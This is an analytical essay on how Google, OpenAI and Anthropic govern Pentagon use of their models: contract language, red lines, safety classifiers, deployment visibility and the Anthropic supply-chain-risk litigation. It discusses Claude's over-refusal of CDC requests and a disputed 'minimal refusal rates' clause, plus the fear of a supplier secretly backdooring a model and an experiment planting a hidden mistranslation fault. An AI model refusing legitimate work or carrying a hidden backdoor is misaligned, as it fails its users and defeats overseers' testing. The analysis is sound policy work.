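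Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote that "should not" means only that the parties would regard a use as unwelcome, and "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", as quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. If the contract said the Pentagon "shall not" use Gemini for mass surveillance, that would create a duty, and Google could claim a breach if the Pentagon ignored it.

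The phrase about human oversight weakens the limit further. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that "appropriate" oversight need not require a human step between identifying a target and firing on it. The phrase can also be read as applying to surveillance, in which case the parties did not even discourage mass surveillance as long as someone suitable was supervising it.

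Suppose a military unit uses Gemini to pick 200 targets a day, and an officer looks through the list each evening, after the strikes. A Google engineer might think this plainly breaks the spirit of the agreement, but the Pentagon could reply that the evening check is appropriate oversight. Even if Google won that argument, it would have shown only that the Pentagon did something it "should not" do. And if Gemini refused to rank the targets, the unit could ask Google to change the filter.

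Bullock thinks Google would then have to comply. In his reading, Google appears obliged to remove any technical safeguard that prevents the Pentagon from achieving a lawful purpose. The reported duty is to "help" adjust the settings, which might leave Google some room to argue about how and how quickly to do so. Settling this would require the full text of the contract. No public record shows whether the Pentagon has asked for any changes.

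Most outside experts think Google's terms are weaker than OpenAI's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called them "strictly weaker" on the available evidence (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Bullock agreed that OpenAI seemed to have a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. But he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

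### What a reviewer could reach

In the drone contest, a reviewer could learn from the Pentagon's announcement what Google's technology was for, but the April agreement described almost no specific uses. A reviewer who asked whether the benefits outweighed the harms would have had to weigh fleet maintenance, translation and target selection together, without knowing how much of each the Pentagon planned to do.

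Google's product was also different. For the contest, it would have had to help build a system for a particular customer, the kind of work that Lemonaid used to examine. In April it sold access to its commercial models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A Google spokesperson defended the deal by saying that such access does not involve developing custom models for the Pentagon. Under the rules that Frey described in 2020, the deal might not have gone to the reviewers for that reason, but it is unclear whether the same distinction still applied in 2026.

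The agreement was also one of a series. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Gemini in December 2025, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for unclassified work across the Pentagon's workforce of three million. The April amendment extended that access to classified networks. A reviewer who examined only the amendment would have seen the same models going to the same customer, and might have missed how much more dangerous their use could become.

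A useful review was still possible. Nobody could foresee every use, but a reviewer could have noticed that "should not" in the draft created no duty. The reviewer could also have asked Google to keep control of its filters, as OpenAI says it did, or to exclude target selection. If the Pentagon refused, the reviewer could have advised Google not to sign.

That recommendation would have been much harder to follow in April than in February. When Google left the drone contest, the Pentagon had not yet punished anyone for refusing its terms. It ordered Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk 16 days later. Nolan notes that by April, Google could argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. Refusing might also have endangered Google's existing Pentagon business. Managers who would leave a contest on an ethics team's advice may not follow its advice to defy the government.

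The most important fact missing from the public record is whether Google's ethics reviewers examined the April agreement. If they did not, the main fault lies in what the process covers. If they examined and approved it, either their standard is too permissive to protect against the uses critics fear, or they thought the risk worth taking. If they objected and executives overruled them, broader coverage would not have helped, because the reviewers lacked the power to stop the agreement. Google could say which of these happened without revealing anything about military operations.

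### Google's defence

Google says it supports government agencies in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. Few of its critics would object to the use of its models for fleet maintenance. It also says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It calls providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

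Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, defended the agreement in a memo to staff the day after Google signed it. He wrote that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. If Google withdrew, the Pentagon would still have models from OpenAI and xAI, and Google would lose whatever influence it has over how officials use AI. Google can also cite the drone contest as evidence that it still turns work down. A Google spokesperson said the company evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year.

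Google told the BBC that it checks whether its contracts with public bodies comply with its AI Principles and acceptable use policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The principles call for human oversight, testing, safeguards and respect for international law. Such a review could catch a project like the drone contest, because the project's documents state its purpose.

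The defence is most convincing about the value of ordinary uses. Refusing all classified work, as some employees wanted Google to do, would have denied the military a translation tool as well as a targeting tool. Turner, who signed their letter, thought a ban on classified contracts was better than no limit but did not think it was the right one.

It is weaker on the uses that the employees feared. If the Pentagon had agreed, Google could have sold it Gemini for logistics and translation and kept a veto over everything else. A commercial model can also help select targets without custom work, as Claude reportedly did in Iran. Reviewing a contract against the AI Principles protects people only if Google can act on the result. Google has said publicly that it opposes certain uses, but the reported terms do not let it block them when they are lawful.

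### A proposal without an answer

In the winter, well before Google signed its contract, more than 900 of its employees publicly called on it to support Anthropic's two limits, and over 100 asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to refuse any deal that crossed them. Dean then signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. Google's leaders had been silent, and his signature made them look less united than they had before.

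In March, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal meant to be something executives could agree to, with contract language and a review body to oversee government deals. He asked experts in military and surveillance law to comment on it. On 1 April he sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, neither replied at first. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. He wrote to the senior staff again, explained that Google might sign at any time, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply, and Google signed 26 days after he first wrote to Hassabis.

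This account comes from Turner alone, and Google does not appear to have given its own. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, in which case Google would have had to walk away or give in. Even so, his story shows that a good proposal can achieve little when nobody has to answer it by a set date. A formal review with a deadline would at least have forced someone to reject the proposal and explain why.

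The April letter reached Sundar Pichai on the day of the signing. It had more than 600 signatories, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that their "proximity to this technology" made them responsible for preventing its most dangerous uses, as SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reported. About a thousand people had signed by early May.

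Google never announced the agreement to its staff. Transformer reported that they learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. The closest Google came to an announcement was a note from Walker, in the middle of a regular newsletter, that expressed support for the "lawful use of AI" but did not mention a deal. This falls short even of informing staff afterwards. Google may have briefed a few safety staff privately, but the researchers who have spoken publicly were not among them.

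Google employees gave Nolan several reasons why this protest failed when the Maven protest had succeeded in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had made people more cautious. Google had also fired more than two dozen employees who protested against Project Nimbus in 2024. OpenAI and xAI had both accepted the same terms by April 2026, whereas no rival had set such an example in 2018.

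### The resignations

Turner left Google after it signed the agreement. In June, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Android phones, resigned over the contracts and said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, had left by early August, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the agreement.

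Two more DeepMind researchers followed in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google lacked the governance or oversight to deploy AI safely and responsibly in military and classified work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left on 20 October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, and had been off work since the day after the Pentagon deal became public, combining sick leave with holiday.

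The agreement was not Liguori's only reason. She was already troubled by Project Nimbus when she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, and she asked to discuss it in a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles about the project on internal channels, and says that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on aggressive language. Her experience bears on Google's claim that employees have channels for raising concerns, because those channels may not reach anyone who can change a contract.

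As far as the public knows, the departures have not changed the agreement, but Google may have lost some of the people most willing to object to the next one. The departures have also made Google's decisions easier to examine, since much of the public evidence comes from leaks and former employees. Google's staff sign a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company, and Liguori spoke out despite the risk that it would sue her. Breese reports that in early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving. The promise covers criticism, so it may not allow a former reviewer to describe what happened to the drone bid or the April contract.

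## OpenAI and Anthropic: limits fixed in advance

Microsoft and Google have reviewers judge some deals individually. In their work with the Pentagon, OpenAI and Anthropic have instead mostly decided once which uses to forbid, put those limits into a contract or software, and let the customer do everything else without asking permission. Their safety staff can help write the limits and build the filters, but nobody at either company approves each use.

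With fixed limits, the Pentagon knows before it signs what it cannot do, and no officer has to wait for a committee. But a fixed limit covers only the uses the company anticipated. For example, an army might move from translating equipment manuals to translating intercepted phone calls. If the callers are foreigners, the new use crosses none of the limits that either company has set, so neither would have a reason to review it, even though a mistranslation could now get someone killed.

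### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI reached its agreement on classified work on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon cut off Anthropic. It had stayed out of such work because it thought its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's three stated red lines prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for making high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens in a "social credit" system.

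Part of the protection is technical. The model runs only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field, and OpenAI runs the safety stack around it. The company says this lets it check for itself that nobody crosses the red lines, and update its classifiers as it learns. It also says it will not supply a model without safety training.

OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but one with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. OpenAI has to rely on its filters and its contract to prevent that.

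The contract language that OpenAI has published is narrower than the red lines:

- **Autonomous weapons:** The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct" them wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- **High-stakes decisions:** The Pentagon may not hand the system decisions that the same rules require a person to approve.
- **Surveillance:** The February text forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance law.

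OpenAI's contract clause on high-stakes automated decisions applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires a person to approve the decision. If neither requires a person to approve the rejection of job applicants, the clause would not stop the Pentagon from letting a model reject them without anyone reading their files, though OpenAI's red line might seem to forbid this. The clause on weapons has the same gap. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials can approve weapons that select their own targets. If they approved one, the Pentagon could argue that its policy did not require human control of that weapon, and that OpenAI's model could therefore direct it. OpenAI would probably disagree, but the Pentagon wrote the policy and would be the first to interpret it.

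The Pentagon can also rewrite its policies, and may soon do so with Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes cannot loosen its limits. The published text cites the directive by its 2023 date, which supports OpenAI's reading for that directive. However, the clause on autonomous weapons mentions "Department policy" without a date. The contract also lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law", which a lawyer could take to mean the law at the time of use. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so another clause may settle the question.

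The amendment of 2 March improved the limits on surveillance. A few days earlier, Amodei had pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. OpenAI's February text relied on existing law, so it probably did not rule this out. The amendment prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. It still does not clearly cover the analysts in the earlier example, who profile Americans by accident while searching a foreign data set.

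### Researchers "in the loop"

OpenAI also promises to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It adds only that the researchers will help to improve the systems over time and that having its staff in the loop provides "additional assurance". OpenAI may therefore mean much less by the phrase than people usually do when they discuss weapons, where a human in the loop is someone who has to approve a strike before it happens.

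That description would fit a researcher who reviewed every sensitive use or one who joined a monthly call. The published terms do not require the Pentagon or OpenAI's managers to tell the researchers about any particular use, nor do they give the researchers a right to see logs, have their advice heard or stop anything.

Suppose one of them learns that a military unit is using the model to build files on people who attended a protest in Ohio. She can tell her managers and cite the red line on surveillance. If they agree, OpenAI can change its classifiers to block such requests, because it kept control of the safety stack, and it can threaten to end the contract. But it has not published who may order such a change, how quickly, or where the researcher can go if her managers say no.

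Altman told his staff that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's technical expertise but not its opinion of military actions. This suggests that the company's researchers could object, for example, that a model confuses ambulances with army trucks, but not that a strike on a particular convoy is unwise.

Altman's division is sensible for strikes but fits surveillance less well. If the files on the protesters were accurate, the researcher would have no technical complaint. She could object only by citing the red line, and her objection would then depend on whether the Pentagon agreed that the files amounted to deliberate surveillance.

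### "Minimal refusal rates"

Biddle reported in The Intercept in September 2026 that a contract amendment called for "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this. Outsiders cannot be sure who is right unless OpenAI or the Pentagon publishes what it signed.

The wording would be awkward for OpenAI, which had written in February that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve its models' performance on national security work. Still, a customer whose legitimate work looks dangerous can reasonably ask for fewer refusals, and even a company with firm limits may have to reduce them. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

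The word "minimal" doesn't distinguish needless refusals from justified ones. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 1,000 requests from a military unit. Of those 40, 35 are harmless questions about explosives from bomb disposal staff, and five are attempts to build a file on an American activist. If the contract called for fewer needless refusals, OpenAI could comply by having the model answer the 35 questions and still refuse the other five requests. The Pentagon could complain about those five refusals as well if the contract called for minimal refusals.

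OpenAI's classifiers are separate from the model, so they could still be used with a model that rarely refuses. The disputed wording might not, then, have removed all protection. But it would have made the classifiers more important, and a safety team would want to test them again before the Pentagon switched to the new model.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Under Anthropic's general usage policy, customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes. Since 2024, the company has allowed itself to write different rules for selected government customers if it judges that the contract and its safeguards limit the harm well enough.

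By January 2026, the rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for businesses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

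Anthropic decides on these exceptions itself, but it does not appear to have published a rule giving its safety team a formal role in the decision. Amodei negotiated with the Pentagon's Emil Michael by email from December 2025 to March 2026. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, also attended Amodei's February meeting with Hegseth.

Technical staff presumably influenced the outcome, since Amodei based his case on what Anthropic had learned from training and testing Claude. In January, he told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But if he had decided to drop both limits, no published rule would have let the safety team stop him. The team also had no published power to block the decision to allow offensive cyber operations, where a misuse specialist might have wanted to ask what would happen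 if an attack spread to a hospital.

Anthropic also could not enforce the rules once the model was in use. The court found that they were "a purely contractual limit". The Pentagon used a special version of the model, Claude Gov, with a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that, to the best of its knowledge, the two limits had not affected a single government mission. That may be true, but Anthropic was not in a good position to know whether the limits had affected missions.

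### The two limits Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth's January memo later made general policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

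Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He thinks mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. A better model would make this problem worse. He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thinks today's models are too unreliable. He accepts that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable but that the Pentagon did not accept.

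A limit that depends on the technology's reliability should change when that reliability does. Someone at Anthropic would then have to decide what error rate is acceptable, which is a natural job for a safety team. Without a procedure for this, the company could keep the limit long after the reason for it had gone, or drop it early to win a contract.

Amodei insists that neither limit interferes with command. He writes that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. In March, he described the two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions. That distinction is clear when a general wants to bomb a bridge, because Anthropic's rules don't address whether the bridge is a good target. It is less clear when a commander wants to let drones pick their own targets in one battle, because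 a rule about a whole category of use also applies to each operation in that category.

### The Pentagon's account

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Heck's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused on 26 February and called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

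On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that the decision about how the military fights belonged to the commander-in-chief. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

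Michael set out the detailed case in a four-page memo on 2 March. In his view, a manageable business negotiation had turned into an unacceptable threat in four steps:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. It asked for a role in approving operational decisions.
3. It used the negotiations for its own publicity and became increasingly hostile in the press.
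4. Its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations that the existing terms clearly allowed, apparently a reference to the inquiry about Venezuela.

Michael also gave technical reasons. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He argued that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

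In a later declaration, Michael traced the second point to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If so, this limit was not really fixed in advance, because the company would have been approving individual uses during a crisis. The judge in California, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Both could be right, since an offer to grant exceptions on request may have seemed accommodating to Anthropic and like a veto to the Pentagon. The two sides could have avoided the problem by writing the exceptions, such as missile defence, into the contract.

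After Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, government lawyers stopped relying on the claim that the company could switch Claude off. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version to reflect its own moral and political views.

This fear has some basis, since developers can train models to behave in ways that testers miss, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic. The Pentagon had also just signed with OpenAI, which openly keeps control of software that could block military requests while the model is running. Perhaps the Pentagon worried less about OpenAI because OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and so had less reason to interfere.

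The Pentagon's more basic complaint does not depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty whenever a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. A commander planning a mission has to know whether the software will work, and a refusal does as much damage even if the supplier's motives are good. This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. The courts had to decide whether it also justifies labelling the original supplier a risk.

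### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two places, and it filed both cases on 9 March. The case in California concerned a procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. That case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. The case before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

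The *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of 26 March went in Anthropic's favor. Judge Lin blocked all the measures before her while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers.

The Pentagon won the second ruling on 8 April, when three appeals judges declined to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Clearinghouse reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

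Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the procurement law's definition of a risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

Much of Lin's reasoning concerned timing. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a hostile company. The email also suggests that the two sides could have agreed on wording, although the draft might show that one side was about to give way.

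On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department "had ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, Bot Mutiny reported. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a risk the law covers.

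The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements. The appeals court traced the designation to the company's refusal to accept contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

The appeals court's explanation is more worrying for a company that wants to fix limits in advance, because the company could avoid that kind of dispute only by giving up the limit. It could avoid a dispute like the one Lin described by negotiating quietly. Neither court held that a company is entitled to sell to the Pentagon with limits attached, and Lin herself wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier.

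I find Henderson's reading more convincing because a saboteur hides his actions, whereas Anthropic put its restrictions in writing and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats. But courts often defer to the executive on national security, and the majority's view was the law in December.

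### Where the dispute stood in December

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned that other American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. As of 20 November, the court had not answered. Morse expected it to agree to a rehearing, partly because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

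There was no public sign of a settlement or a new contract by early December, so both rulings applied. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling, which ABC News described as still in effect in late September, protected Anthropic from the wider boycott.

The government was still doing some work with the company. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials that month, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. It is unclear whether Anthropic's two limits apply to that work.

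Other companies will have noticed how much money Anthropic could lose in the dispute, and a safety researcher at one of them who proposes a firm red line can now expect the finance department to raise that cost. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime, but Lin attributed the company's resilience to her own order, which had blocked most of the measures since March.

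### Strong words and working filters

OpenAI and Anthropic have each accused the other of relying on weak safeguards. On the night the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, Amodei told his staff in a message that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. OpenAI wrote that other AI companies had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, and claimed that its own agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

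Anthropic's limits were clearer than OpenAI's because they did not depend on what the law or Pentagon policy required. But the California ruling largely supports OpenAI's criticism, since Anthropic could not see or block a breach. OpenAI accepted more qualified wording and kept filters that could stop a request immediately. The filters work only if they detect the request and managers are willing to leave them on when the Pentagon objects. A company could combine Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's filters if a customer would accept both.

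| | OpenAI, under its 2026 agreement | Anthropic, under its terms before the break |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | OpenAI and the Pentagon agree on the contract; OpenAI alone controls the filters | Anthropic, in a usage policy that the Pentagon's contractors accept |
| Who checks it? | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff, though the Pentagon is the first to interpret the law | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic cannot see the prompts |
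| When? | At signing, then while the model is in use | At signing; the Pentagon also tests each new model before deploying it |
| Who can stop a use? | OpenAI's filters can block a request, and its managers can end the contract after a breach; its safety researchers have no published right to stop anything | The Pentagon; Anthropic cannot block a request or switch off a deployed model, but could decline to supply the next one |

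## What a company can see of classified use

Anthropic had clear limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude but could not see whether anyone crossed them. Secrecy is a problem for both prior review and later notice, because both depend on someone describing the use. How much a developer can find out for itself depends largely on who runs the computers and how many contracts separate it from the user.

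### Three ways to run a model

A customer can send requests to a model on the developer's cloud or run a copy on its own premises, either with a live connection to the developer or on an air-gapped network. The usual arrangements are as follows, though a contract can change the first two.

| | Developer's cloud | Customer's premises, live connection | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs? | The developer | The customer, which may send some to the developer | The customer or its contractor |
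| Do classifiers report back? | Yes | Only what the customer has agreed to send | No |
| Can the developer suspend service? | Yes, at once | Only if the software needs the developer's permission to keep running | No, but it can withhold the next version |

Suppose an intelligence unit sends a model 10,000 requests a day, and a classifier flags 12 of them as possible surveillance of Americans. If the model runs on the developer's own cloud, the developer could block those 12 and suspend the unit's account that afternoon, but it might not be allowed to read the requests. Microsoft had promised not to open the Israeli military's files, and the GSA clause restricts what suppliers can do with the government's logs.

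If the model ran on the unit's premises with a live connection to the developer, the developer might receive only a daily count of flagged requests. It would know that requests had been flagged, but not what they contained. The developer could keep the ability to suspend the service by designing the software to stop working unless it renewed a licence every week. But an army would be reluctant to depend on software that might stop when a cable broke. If the army insisted that the model keep running without the connection, it could also avoid a suspension by unplugging the cable.

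On an air-gapped network, the 12 requests would stay on the customer's server until someone authorized to release them did so. The developer might read about them in a quarterly report, if the contract required one. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, does not depend on the supplier's policies. Grogan is writing about open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the same is true in practice of any copy the government can run by itself. A safety team can therefore influence such a copy only before delivery.

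A model can run in a classified cloud without its developer being able to see how it is used. The cloud may be cut off from the internet, and another company may run it. Outside cloud providers helped test and deploy Claude for the Pentagon, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it.

OpenAI's promise to deploy only in the cloud matters less than its promise to run its safety stack there. It has not said publicly whether flagged requests on a classified network reach its own staff, or whether those staff need the Pentagon's permission to act on them. Publishing the contract's monitoring clauses would help settle how much OpenAI can see. So would publishing a yearly count of the alerts its staff examined, which need not reveal anything about military operations.

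### What Anthropic could observe or switch off

The best evidence about a classified deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. In a sworn statement summarised by AIChief, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described an air-gapped system managed by an outside contractor. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not dispute that Anthropic's part in deploying Claude ended once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor.

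A deployed model does not change as people use it, and Anthropic cannot patch it. To alter its behaviour, the company has to train a new model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test that model on prompts that resemble real work and decide whether to install it. Anthropic does not supervise the tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

Anthropic learns something about how Claude performs from that feedback, but only what the customer chooses to report. A unit will probably complain if Claude is too slow at summarising reports, but a unit using Claude to track protesters has no reason to mention that it does this very well.

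In April 2026, Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). By then the government had largely dropped its claim that the company could switch Claude off. On 17 March, Emil Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The Pentagon had also been auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not tell the California court that it had found any.

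Bot Mutiny reported that the appeals court accepted the concern about new versions. The court reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes a hearing in California on 30 July at which James Harlow, a government lawyer, compared Claude with a rifle. He said the military can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed its specifications, but it cannot inspect an AI model in the same way. Judge Lin asked whether a drone maker could also hide harmful software in a new shipment. Harlow replied that AI models are far larger and more opaque than ordinary software.

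An experiment could narrow this disagreement. Outside researchers could train a hidden fault, such as mistranslating place names in one region, into a copy of a model and see whether the Pentagon's testers found it. If the testers usually succeeded, the Pentagon would have less reason to fear a supplier's next version. If they usually failed, it would have good reason to worry about every supplier, including those that accept "any lawful use".

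Showing that it could not interfere with a military operation helped Anthropic in California. But to show this, the company also had to show that it could not detect or stop a forbidden operation, which is discouraging for anyone who wants its safety team to supervise military use.

### What a security clearance adds

To see classified information in the United States, a person generally needs a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement, and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. A company also needs a facility clearance to take on classified work, but a clearance does not oblige anyone to share secrets with its holder. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and still could not read the Pentagon's prompts.

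Clearances can still be very useful to a safety team. A cleared researcher can sit with the people who use a model, notice when they trust it too much, and suggest a better test. Without a clearance, the researcher would have to guess what the work is like from public manuals and the customer's general description.

The researcher may struggle to get others to act on what she finds. Suppose she learns that a unit is using the model to rank people for arrest using intercepted phone calls, and that the model often confuses two common surnames. Her head of safety has no clearance, so describing the programme to him could be a crime. Even a cleared colleague may have no need to know. She could perhaps ask the team to retest the model on surnames from the region, which might fix the error. But if she thinks the company should withdraw, she would have to ask her managers to give up a contract without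 telling them why.

A company can reduce this problem by getting clearances for at least one executive with the authority to suspend a use and one safety researcher whose job does not depend on the contract. It could also ask the government to agree in advance that both need to know about certain uses, such as target selection. Otherwise, the only cleared staff may be engineers whose job is to satisfy the customer, and the people with the power to object may not know about these uses.

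The government would still have a good deal of control over this arrangement, because it grants clearances, can withdraw them, and decides who needs to know. A cleared executive who suspended a use might be unable to explain the decision to the company's board or staff, while the Pentagon could give its own version in public. Companies would need to settle beforehand how the two sides would handle such a dispute.

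### Integrators and resellers

Anthropic set limits on military use through agreements with other companies. The contractors that offered Claude on their platforms agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and Michael's memo refers to the terms of Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's "Prime contractor". If a military unit had broken a limit under that arrangement, Anthropic's most direct complaint would have been against the contractor.

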